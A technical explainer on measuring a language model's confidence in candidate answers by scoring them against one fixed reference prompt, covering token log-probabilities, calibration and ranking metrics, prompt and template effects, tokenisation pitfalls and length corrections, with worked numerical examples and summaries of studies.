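# Measuring a language model's confidence in an answer against a fixed reference prompt

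## What it means to score an answer against a fixed prompt

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Most people use one to write answers, but the same computation can also score an existing answer, whether the model or a person wrote it. Given a question followed by the answer, the model computes a probability for each piece of the answer. Researchers use these probabilities as measures of confidence. A developer can use them to pick the best of ten drafts, withhold an answer that looks unreliable, or check another system's output.

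A language model's measured confidence in an answer depends on the text before the answer, so measurements taken with different prompts are not directly comparable. One solution is to write a single statement of the task, the *reference prompt*, and score every *candidate answer* against it, including answers produced with a different *generating prompt*.

### From token probabilities to a score

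Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand and the candidate answer takes two tokens, "Well" and "ington". If the model gives "Well" a probability of .50 after the prompt, and "ington" a probability of .98 after the prompt plus "Well", the whole answer has probability .50 × .98 = .49.

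Long answers multiply many small numbers together, so people work with logarithms, which add instead. A token's log-probability is 0 when the model gives it probability 1 and falls further below zero as the token gets less likely. Here the two values are −.693 and −.020, and their sum is −.713. In general, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$,

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}),$$

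where $a_{<i}$ means the answer tokens before the $i$-th. The model doesn't have to write anything for this. The software supplies the answer's tokens and records the probability that the model gave to each one.

This sum is one example of a score. In general, a score is a function $s(x, a)$ that takes the reference prompt $x$ and a candidate answer $a$ and uses the model to return a number, with higher numbers meaning more support for the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to study factual knowledge and tries several different functions as $s$. The number can come from how likely the model is to give the answer, from asking the model whether the answer is correct, from asking it for a probability or a grade, or from a small classifier applied to the model's hidden activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output).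 Some of these methods need extra wording, such as "Is this answer correct?", which is part of $s$ and stays the same for every candidate.

The score $s(x, a)$ doesn't take the generating prompt as an input, so two identical answer texts get the same score whatever prompts produced them, apart from noise in methods that draw samples.

### Why the prompt stays fixed

A team that puts one question to a model under twenty different wordings may want to know which of the resulting answers the model supports most. Scoring each answer after its own prompt gives misleading comparisons, because the score also depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) demonstrates this across five open models and four question-answering datasets by holding each answer and its correctness label fixed and changing only the text before the answer. The score was the geometric mean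 of the answer's token probabilities, which removes the direct effect of length. It averaged .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

They also compared two answers to the same question from the same model, each generated with a different prompt. When both answers were scored after the bare question, their scores differed by .008 on average. When both were scored after the prompt that had generated one of them, that answer scored .187 higher than the other. So an answer scores higher after its own prompt, and if every answer is scored that way, the comparison is partly between prompts. For the same reason, a reference prompt that was also used to generate some of the candidates will favour those candidates.

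Roles and pressure from users make the problem worse. If a prompt tells the model to reply as an eighteenth-century physician, "bloodletting" may be a very probable answer to a question about fever, but much less probable after the plain question. Measuring the model's support for bloodletting as a medical claim requires the plain question. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and then sent a follow-up message. Asking it to answer again turned 5 right answers wrong, while naming a plausible wrong answer turned 77 wrong. If that conversation stays in the prompt, the new answer may get a high probability mostly because the model can easily copy a string the user just typed. Scoring the new answer against the original question alone removes that string from the prompt.

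A reference prompt is easiest to justify when the answer comes from another model or a person, because there may be no generating prompt to use instead. But Kim and Kang point out that these outside answers tend to get lower token scores than answers the model generated in the same context, so a cut-off tuned on the model's own answers does not carry over to them.

A fixed reference prompt is still not neutral. Kim and Kang argue that no context is neutral, and when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, they recommend using the prompt that produced the answer. A fixed prompt makes scores comparable between answers from different places, but this is a good reason to use one only when there are such answers to compare.

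### Three meanings of "internal confidence"

People who ask how confident a model is "internally" can mean different quantities. One is the model's tendency to produce the answer, measured by the probability it assigns to those words or by how often it gives that answer over repeated samples. Another is its judgment when prompted to check the answer, which can be a confidence figure it writes out or P(True), the probability it gives to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A third is the information about correctness that a classifier, usually called a *probe*, can decode from the activations, whether or not that information affects the model's output.

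Gekhman and colleagues give an example in which all three differ. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The scores come from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | .980 | .465 |
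| Volvo | yes | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | no | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | no | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | .245 | .028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | .002 |

When the model answers freely, it mostly writes "BMW". When asked to check proposed answers, it gives a probability above .92 to four that cannot all be right. The probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, so it correctly orders all eight possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. P(True) correctly orders five of these pairs, and the production probability three. The probe's scores for the correct answers, .465 and .080, are odd as probabilities, though, because they would make both answers more likely wrong than right. This is one striking case, but over about 1,700 questions, the probe's average relative advantage over the best of the other scores ranged from 14 percent for a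 Llama model to 57 percent for Gemma.

A gap like this need not mean that a model is hiding what it knows. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), which examined mismatches between models' answers and probes on their activations, found only a few cases that looked like deception and attributed most of the disagreement to different prediction pathways inside the model. What a probe decodes also depends on the labels researchers fit it to. The usual labels record what is true in the world, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises using them as a stand-in for what the model knows, because the model may never have met the fact in training. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), the probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, rather than whether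 an answer was right. Across the five Qwen2.5 models in that study, stated confidence and the probe's output had a pooled rank correlation of only .086, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

The measures also respond differently to the same event. When the user in Tran's experiment challenged an answer and proposed a wrong one, P(True) for Qwen2.5-7B fell by .26 on average, while the length-adjusted probability of the model's current answer rose by .02. The details differed in four other models, but the measures still disagreed.

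Any of these measures can be wrong, because a model that has absorbed a popular misconception can produce it readily and endorse it on inspection. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) adds that even treating sampling frequencies as degrees of belief requires an assumption, because the randomness in sampling comes from the procedure that picks tokens and need not match the model's uncertainty about the world.

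### One answer or the whole question

Confidence in an answer also differs from uncertainty about a question. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as $U(x)$, which depends only on the question, and confidence as $C(x, y)$, which also depends on a particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. If we invent numbers for this example, a model might give Paris a probability of .6, Lyon .3 and Toulouse .1. The entropy of that distribution, a standard measure of its spread, is about .90 whichever answer we score, but the model's confidence is .6 for Paris and .1 for Toulouse.

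An uncertainty measure gives every candidate answer to the same question the same value, so it can't choose between them. It can still flag questions that deserve a second look. Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicts whether a given response is correct more reliably than uncertainty does. But low confidence doesn't always mean the response is wrong. Their example is the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible, and a well-informed model may split its probability between them.

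### How to tell whether a score is any good

Testing a score requires *correctness labels*, a record of which candidate answers are right. Here are six invented answers to six different questions. For the squared error, "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0.

| Score | Label | Squared error | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | .0025 | .9025 |
| .90 | wrong | .8100 | .8100 |
| .80 | right | .0400 | .6400 |
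| .70 | right | .0900 | .4900 |
| .60 | wrong | .3600 | .3600 |
| .30 | wrong | .0900 | .0900 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right answers score .95, .80 and .70, and three wrong answers include one at .90 and two below .70, there are nine pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer at .95 scores higher than all three wrong ones, and the other two right answers each score higher than two. The right answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of about .78.

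The Brier score is the mean squared error, and lower is better. The third column sums to 1.3925, and dividing by six gives a score of about .232. The mistake made at .90 confidence accounts for more than half of that score.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how closely the scores match the probability of being right. About 80 percent of answers with scores near .8 should be right, for example. ECE groups the answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With two bins split at .75, the upper bin has a mean score of .883 and an accuracy of .667, a gap of .217. The lower bin has a mean score of .533 and an accuracy of .333, a gap of .200. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is about .208.

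Squaring every score keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC is still 7/9. The Brier score drops to about .199. With the split still at .75, ECE drops to about .189, and the answer that scored .80 now scores .64 and moves to the lower bin. Both measures improve because the original scores were too high, averaging .71 when only half the answers were right. People often treat ranking and calibration as separate jobs because a calibration map, fitted afterwards on labelled answers, can correct the level of the scores but can't fix a bad ranking if it preserves their order. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the AUROC of the token score rose from .568 to .757 when they moved from the bare question to the generating prompt, so the change of prompt reordered the answers as well as raising their scores.

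ECE can be zero even when a score contains no information about any particular answer. Matta and colleagues point out that this happens when every answer gets the same score, equal to the overall accuracy. If all six answers get a score of .50, ECE is exactly zero, but AUROC falls to .5 and the Brier score rises from .232 to .25, which is worse. ECE also depends on the bins. If each of the six answers gets its own bin, the ECE of the original scores rises from .208 to .392.

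In real data, stated confidence can come close to the constant forecaster. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured a lower ECE for stated confidence than for agreement among sampled answers (.033 against .068), but agreement had the better Brier score (.147 against .171). Stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

Ranking measures have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how far confidence is over- or understated as long as the order is preserved. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, raise this objection to a relative of AUROC, and consider it a major flaw when people will use the confidence score to accept or reject answers. They favour proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. The objection matters for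 a rule like "answer only when at least 80 percent sure", which depends on the level of confidence, but not for picking the best of ten drafts, which depends only on their order.

An AUROC over many questions can also mislead when a reference prompt is used, as it usually is, to compare answers to the same question. A score can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined the two separately. Once its baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little across questions early in the model's reasoning, but they still distinguished a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. When candidates answer the same question, the relevant pairs are those within that question, as in the tallies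 of three, five and eight for the Volvo B58.

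## Choosing and fixing the reference prompt and the answer text

To score every candidate under the same conditions, a developer has to fix every token of the model's input. The input includes the task statement, any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and the answer itself. Each of these can change the score, so it is best to settle them in order before scoring anything.

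### Preparing the prompt and the answer

The task statement contains the question, any document the question refers to, and the form of answer wanted, such as a name, a number or a single letter. It omits roles, hints and earlier replies from the generating prompts. An example is "Answer with a short name or phrase and no explanation. What is the capital of New Zealand?" Stating the form matters because a chat model may respond to a plain question with a full sentence, which makes "Wellington" an unlikely first word even if the model would name it later in the sentence. In the experiments by Kim and Kang described below, adding an instruction to answer briefly improved the token score's ranking more than any other single edit to the prompt.

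The next step is to fix the system prompt and the chat template, the format that wraps each message in the markers the model saw in training. Templates can add text the developer didn't type. Among the models Kim and Kang used, the Qwen2.5 template inserts a default system prompt with the model's name and maker, and the Ministral-3 template inserts a long one with a placeholder for the date. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B's turn starts with an empty block where the reasoning would go. A template that fills in today's date changes the reference prompt slightly every day. Saving the template's final output rather than the input message makes such changes visible.

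The next choice is where the answer starts. A label such as "Answer:" can end the user's turn or open the model's turn. The placement makes little difference to the ranking, but it can change whether the answer begins with a space, which affects how the answer is tokenized.

If a candidate answer came with reasoning, the reasoning should be removed and only the conclusion scored. Leaving the reasoning in front of the answer would give each candidate a different context, which the fixed prompt is meant to prevent. An argument for an answer can also make that answer probable whether or not the argument is sound.

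It is easy to extract the conclusion incorrectly. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. Their software looked for the answer letter at the start of the output. Under four ordinary prompts, the five main models averaged about 80 percent correct. Under a prompt to think step by step, measured accuracy fell to 14 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. These outputs tended to start with words like "The" or "Let", so the software marked them wrong regardless of the letter at the end.

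Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer:" recovered 94 percent of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and restricting the model's next output to one of the four letters recovered all of it. The text search did worst on Qwen-2.5-7B, whose outputs sometimes repeated one letter over and over. In a confidence measurement, an extraction error corrupts both the scored string and its correctness label, so someone should read a sample of the extracted answers.

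The extracted text also needs a consistent form, without Markdown, quotation marks, closing full stops or lead-ins such as "It's". Kim and Kang did not strip Markdown, and 342 of the 3,837 answers from Ministral-3-8B kept their asterisks. If only one of two candidates has asterisks, the difference between their scores partly reflects the formatting. Grading can use heavier normalisation than scoring. Lowercasing everything is harmless when checking an answer against the dataset, but the model may give "wellington" a much lower probability than "Wellington".

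Changes to the words themselves need more care. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations at an answer's last token and, for one question about lenses, scored "Concave lens" at .07 and "Concave" at 1.00. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence also varies between accepted spellings of a correct answer. Any rule for shortening or expanding names therefore has to apply to all candidate answers.

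Replacing a candidate with the dataset's reference answer goes too far, because the score then measures the model's support for the correct answer instead of its support for the candidate. This change in what was measured also made the score look better when Kim and Kang tried the replacement under the generating prompt. Its AUROC rose from .757 to .783, although the mean token score fell from .732 to .273. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference answer to use.

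The last step is to turn the answer into the tokens the model would have produced. Many tokenisers store a leading space as part of the following word, so " Well" and "Well" are different tokens with separate probabilities. If the prompt ends in a space and the answer starts without one, the software may score a sequence the model would almost never write. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Most models were more accurate when the space and the answer letter formed one token, and calibration usually improved too, by up to a factor of four for Gemma 3 4B.

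One check is to have the model answer a few questions under the reference prompt and then score those answers with the scoring software. The tokens should match those from generation exactly, and the probabilities almost exactly. Scoring several inputs together can cause small differences. Kim and Kang saw differences of up to .010 in the average score of identical strings, and they scored Qwen3.5-9B one input at a time because padding the inputs in a batch to equal length changed its scores.

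For multiple-choice tasks, the researcher must also decide whether to use the raw probability of the answer letter or normalise it over the valid letters. Suppose the model gives A a probability of .20 and the other three letters .10 between them, with the remaining .70 on words such as "The". The normalised probability of A is .20/.30, or about .67. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed expected calibration error (ECE) both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by .149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, ECE was .891 with raw probabilities and .066 with normalised ones. They prefer normalised probabilities because they are easier to compare between studies, but these don't show when the model was unlikely to start with a letter at all.

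### How the text before the answer changes the score

Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They used four datasets, TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU, all posed as open questions. Each of the 20 pairings of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 answers.

The model produced each answer once, under a prompt to write a short guess after the word "Guess:" and then the probability that the guess was correct. The answer, its label and the stated probability all stayed fixed, so the experiment can also compare the stated probability with the token score (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities).

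| Measure | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare question ending in "Answer:" | .149 | .568 | .309 |
| Token score, bare question, "Answer:" opens the model's turn | .185 | .549 | .297 |
| Token score, generating prompt with "Guess:" | .732 | .757 | .308 |
| Stated confidence (same in every case) | not reported | .702 | .433 |

The token score ranked answers better under the generating prompt than under the bare question in all 20 pairings. Its average AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence under the generating prompt, but lower under the bare question. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the better measure changed with the prompt and the statistical intervals supported the winner under both prompts. Two teams could therefore study the same answers from the same model and reach opposite conclusions about which kind of confidence to trust.

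The prompt changed the direction of the calibration error, although the ECEs (.309 and .308) are almost equal. The mean score was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings after the bare question, but above it in all 20 under the generating prompt. How often the model is right therefore largely determines which prompt gives the lower ECE. The generating prompt had the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 pairings with accuracy above .5, and in none of those with accuracy below .5.

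To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, they added its parts one at a time and tried each version with both labels. These are the AUROCs:

| Instruction in the user's turn | "Answer:" before the answer | "Guess:" before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 | .611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | .722 | .719 |
| Generating prompt without its probability request | .742 | .759 |
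| Full generating prompt | .709 | .757 |

Most of the gain comes with the instruction to give only a short guess. After that, the choice of label hardly matters. When the label is "Guess:", asking for a probability barely changes the ranking but raises the mean score from .663 to .732. When the label is "Answer:", the same request lowers the AUROC from .742 to .709, possibly because the prompt specifies a different label. The size of each effect depends on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't assign a fixed share of the improvement to any one part of the prompt.

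The short-guess instruction also shares much of its wording with the generating prompt, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of specifying the answer's form from the benefit of resembling that prompt. A multiple-choice version suggests that the benefit comes from specifying the form. In that version, even the plain prompt told the model to reply with one letter, and the effect of switching prompts on ECE shrank to .057 or less for four of the five models (all but Qwen3.5-9B).

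An answer's score also depends on how closely the reference prompt resembles the prompt that generated the answer. Under the full generating prompt, the answer it produced scored .187 higher on average than the answer from the short-guess prompt. This average understates the effect because the two answers were often the same string. On the roughly 60 percent of questions where they differed, the advantage was .318. Under the short-guess instruction, the order reversed, and the answer from the full generating prompt scored .121 lower. Greedy decoding should produce this pattern because it always takes the most probable next token, which favors answers with high probability under the prompt that generated them.

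The bare question treated the two sets of answers almost equally, with a difference of .016 where they differed, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC .568). The answers from the short-guess prompt had an AUROC of .775 under that prompt. This fell by .045 to .730 under the other full prompt, which also specified the form of the answer but had not generated these answers, and by about .20 to .573 after the bare question. These results suggest that, as a better compromise, a reference prompt should specify the form of the answer and, if possible, should not be one of the prompts that generated the candidates. The evidence comes from two similar prompts and short factual answers, and Kim and Kang did not test long answers or answers that follow reasoning.

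The effect persisted in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, where the token score again ranked answers better under the generating prompt in every pairing. It was less consistent in the base versions of the original five models, which have had no instruction tuning. Their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 pairings, although many of their answers were excluded because they didn't follow the requested format.

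No prompt is neutral, so a confidence cut-off is meaningful only for a particular prompt and source of answers. When scored under the full generating prompt, answers generated with that prompt had an average confidence of .732, while answers from the short-guess prompt averaged .545. The same model wrote both sets, but a cut-off of .65 would accept an answer with the first set's average score and reject one with the second's.

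Answers from outside the model can score much lower. On questions the model got wrong, its confidence under the generating prompt averaged .658 for its own answers and .105 for the dataset's correct answers. The same cut-off would reject most of those correct answers. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating a check on outside answers with labelled answers from the same source. The check also needs recalibrating if the prompt changes.

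### Paraphrases and prompt variants

A missing instruction can change the score this much, so small rewordings might too. Xia and colleagues tested ten wordings of the task with 11 models, ten confidence measures and four question-answering datasets. For each question, they kept the wordings that led to equivalent answers and computed the standard deviation of the score across them. Their robustness measure is one minus the average of these standard deviations, so 1 means that wording made no difference.

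Robustness was about .95 for length-adjusted answer probability, between .93 and .95 for P(True), and .98 or .99 for stated confidence, depending on the dataset. A value of .95 means the score for a typical question varied by about .05 around its mean. The probe on the answer's last token was the least robust, at .86 to .92.

This fits with Kim and Kang's results, because all ten of their wordings ask for a short answer or an answer without explanation. The wordings differ in phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer", but none omits the instruction about the answer's form, so the results don't show what happens without it. Kim and Kang also excluded wordings that changed the answer, which left 64 to 88 percent of wordings depending on the dataset, and scored each answer under the wording that produced it. Both choices favour stability. A reference prompt often has to score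 answers it did not produce, and the variation could be larger for those.

High average robustness can also hide failures on single questions. When asked to name the electrode where oxidation occurs, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered "the anode" under all ten wordings, but its P(True) was 1.00 under five and 0.00 under the other five. The answer's length-adjusted probability stayed between 0.72 and 1.00. A measure will look very robust without being useful if it gives every answer nearly the same score.

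The wording of the confidence question matters more than the wording of the task. When Xia and colleagues varied the request for stated confidence, including the scale and the choice of numbers or phrases, robustness fell from .986 to .913, which is about six times as much variation. If a score depends on a second question, the exact text of that question needs to stay as fixed as the reference prompt.

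Results with newer commercial models are similar when averages and individual scores are considered separately. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) rescored fixed answers under equivalent prompts. Changing only the prompt moved the scores of between 4.0 and 9.1 percent of answers across a threshold of .8. A paraphrase raised the AUROC for a DeepSeek model from .920 to .944, while two variants lowered it for Claude Sonnet from .959 to .927 and .909. The samples contained only nine and eight wrong answers, respectively, so those AUROC changes could easily be noise, but the threshold crossings are a direct count.

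Two other studies found less sensitivity. In *I-CALM* (2026), the error and calibration figures for GPT-4o mini's stated confidence had overlapping intervals across paraphrased prompts. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two confidence requests on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores correlated at .84 to .88. These findings are compatible with the threshold crossings. A correlation of .86 leaves about a quarter of the variance in one set of scores unexplained by the other, which is enough to move answers near a threshold across it.

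More drastic changes of format can stop a measurement from working. The audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee used five prompt variants with the same confidence request: a paraphrase, a different order of instructions, three worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a version with no explicit instruction. Under the paraphrase, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number for only 0.2 percent of items in a sentiment task, compared with more than 80 percent under most other variants. An average over the variants would have looked moderate and hidden the failure.

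The audit also measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy, leaving out the reasoning variant. For ten instruction-tuned models across five tasks, the gap ranged from .008 to .916, and model size did not reliably predict it. On the sentiment task, it was .084 for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and .500 for the larger Mistral-7B. A prompt tested on one model therefore needs testing again on the next. Because these gaps are in accuracy, they don't show how much the score of a fixed answer would change.

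### One fixed prompt or several

The alternative to a single reference prompt is to write several wordings, score every candidate under each, and average the scores. If the quirks of four wordings were independent, averaging would halve the standard deviation they cause in the score. Flaws that all the wordings share would remain, so four bare questions with no instruction about the form of the answer would probably have the same weakness as one. Averaging over very different prompts also makes little sense, because if their scores sit at very different levels, the result mostly depends on how many prompts of each kind are included.

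The choice of averaging method can also change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of .90 and .001 under two wordings, and another has .30 under both. The ordinary mean is about .45 for the first and .30 for the second. Averaging log-probabilities and converting back gives .03 and .30, which reverses the order. The log average is stricter because one very low probability can greatly lower a candidate's score, even when a formatting problem caused it.

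Researchers have used averages over prompts mainly to choose a prompt. In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared methods for choosing among 100 prompts per dataset without correctness labels. One method averages the answer probabilities over all the prompts, treats the top answer as provisionally correct, and selects the prompt that agrees with these answers most often. No method was best on all 13 datasets. The study used older models and measured classification performance, so the prompt that performs best there may not give the best confidence score. A developer with a few hundred labelled candidates can compare prompts directly on the intended use and then check the best one on different questions.

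Neither Kim and Kang nor Xia and colleagues tested whether averaging over prompt wordings ranks fixed answers better, so one carefully written prompt is the sensible default. It takes less compute and is easier to reproduce. It should be tested against perhaps five paraphrases that all specify the same answer form. The test should check whether paraphrasing changes the order of the answers, if the score is used to pick the best one, or moves answers across the threshold, if the score is used with a cut-off. If either happens often, averaging is worth trying, with the same set of wordings for every candidate.

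### What to report

Published work often leaves these choices unclear. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies that compared stated confidence with some probability-based measure. Of the fifteen methods in them, eleven came with an explicit statement of the prompt and the answer's position. They chose the studies by targeted search, so the count does not estimate how common the problem is. Drawing on their checklist and on the recommendations of Karmakar and Chatterjee, a report on a confidence score should state:

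- the exact model version and the full reference prompt as it comes out of the chat template, including the system prompt and the point where the answer begins
- the source of the candidates, with the generating prompt and decoding settings for any that a model wrote
- the rules for extracting and normalising answers, and the share of outputs where extraction failed
- the tokenisation of the answer, the way its token probabilities combine into one score, and the exact wording of any extra question about confidence
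- the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, with the ECE bins and statistical intervals
- the change in scores, rankings and threshold decisions across a stated set of paraphrases

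## Scoring by how likely the model is to give the answer

Calculating the probability of a candidate answer after the reference prompt takes little compute and doesn't require asking the model whether the answer is correct. The probability also depends on the answer's length, its wording and the number of other reasonable replies. Researchers correct for these effects in several ways, and the choice of correction can change which of two candidates scores higher.

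### Computing the score

The software joins the reference prompt and the candidate answer into one sequence of tokens and runs the model over it once. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the supplied text instead of from its own earlier choices. The pass gives next-token probabilities at every position, so the output at the prompt's last token contains the probability of the answer's first token, the output at the first answer token contains the probability of the second, and so on. Scoring a 50-token answer therefore takes one pass instead of the 50 sequential steps needed to generate it.

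Models end a reply with a special token, and the developer has to decide whether to include its probability in the score. Without it, the probability of "Paris" covers every reply that starts with "Paris", including "Paris, Texas". *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) points out that unfinished sequences are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't be added like those of separate outcomes. Including the end token solves this, but it lowers the score of an answer that the model would usually follow with a full stop or an explanation. Stating the form of the answer in the reference prompt should reduce that penalty.

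Below, $\ell(a \mid x)$ stands for the summed log-probability introduced earlier, and $n$ for the number of scored tokens in the candidate $a$. The mean log-probability is $\ell(a \mid x)/n$, and exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the candidates form a closed set $a_1, \dots, a_K$, a softmax turns their summed log-probabilities into shares that add up to 1:

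$$q(a_k) = \frac{\exp \ell(a_k \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp \ell(a_j \mid x)}.$$

The null-prompt contrast needs a second pass, with a prompt $x_0$ that doesn't contain the question:

$$c(a) = \ell(a \mid x) - \ell(a \mid x_0).$$

Many papers call this contrast pointwise mutual information, or PMI. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, $x_0$ is just the word "Answer:".

Here are all four scores for two invented answers to the same question.

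| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | .4, .6 | .25, .9, .95, .95 |
| Product (summed log-probability) | .24 (−1.43) | .203 (−1.59) |
| Geometric mean (mean log-probability) | .49 (−.71) | .67 (−.40) |
| Softmax share | .54 | .46 |
| Probability after the null prompt | .02 | .001 |
| Null-prompt contrast | 2.48 | 5.31 |

A scores higher on the product because the model is more likely to write it in full. B scores higher on the geometric mean because its last three tokens are nearly certain. B also scores much higher on the contrast, because adding the question makes A 12 times as likely and B 203 times as likely.

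Combining corrections can change the result again. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) adjusts for length and then subtracts the null score. If both terms are per-token averages, the contrast is 1.24 for A and 1.33 for B, so B's large lead almost disappears. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "normalised" alone how a score was computed.

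The softmax share also depends on which other candidates are in the set. Adding a third answer with a probability of .40 would cut A's share from .54 to .28, although A's own probability is unchanged. Duplicate strings should be removed before the shares are computed. The shares add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong. Corrected scores can also go through a softmax, but Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that the result is no longer the model's own probability.

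### Length

The product .24 is the probability that the model writes answer A word for word immediately after the prompt. The model's support for the claim is only one influence on that number. In a programming example from *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025), the task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B gave a higher probability to an incorrect loop over the odd positions than to a correct one-line solution.

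Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the summed log-probability tends to penalise long answers. Averaging over tokens can overcorrect, because the first token or two often carry most of the uncertainty and the rest complete a name or phrase that has already begun. Answer B's first token has a probability of only .25, but three easily predicted tokens raise its geometric mean to .67.

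In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found both biases in real outputs. When Llama 3.1 8B translated German into English, the uncertainty computed from the whole sequence's probability rose with length (regression slope .445), while the per-token version fell (−.076). Two of the three measures of translation quality showed no significant trend with length, so most of the rise in whole-sequence uncertainty came from length itself rather than from worse translations.

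Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

$$s'(a) = s(a) - (\alpha n + \beta).$$

This uses the data to estimate how much an extra token usually lowers the summed log-probability. Suppose typical answers score −1.0 at two tokens and −2.2 at four. Answer A has two tokens and scores −1.43, which is 0.43 below the usual score for its length. Answer B has four tokens and scores −1.59, which is 0.61 above the usual score for its length.

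Length sometimes predicts quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell as solutions got longer, probably because harder problems need more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line to labelled answers and use it to add the real relationship between length and quality back into the score. They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst answers first. On translation, the correction raised this ratio by .09 to .18 for whole-sequence probability, depending on the quality measure, and by .02 to .05 for the per-token version. On GSM8K, it left the ratio unchanged for whole-sequence probability and raised it by .09 for the per-token version. These results compare outputs for different inputs, so a developer who wants to rank several answers to one question should test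 the correction on that task.

Length normalisation may make little difference for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. Its measure combines the probabilities of several sampled responses. Normalisation made only small, inconsistent differences on short visual questions, but it gave the best results on responses averaging 1,740 tokens, where raw probabilities become extremely small.

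Results on multiple-choice tests don't favour a single adjustment either. Some researchers divide an option's score by its number of characters instead of tokens, so that the result doesn't depend on how the tokeniser splits words. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that this often ranked options better on the common-sense benchmarks HellaSwag and PIQA, but not for every training method. *Dual-objective Language Models* uses character normalisation on five benchmarks, PMI on three and no adjustment on another.

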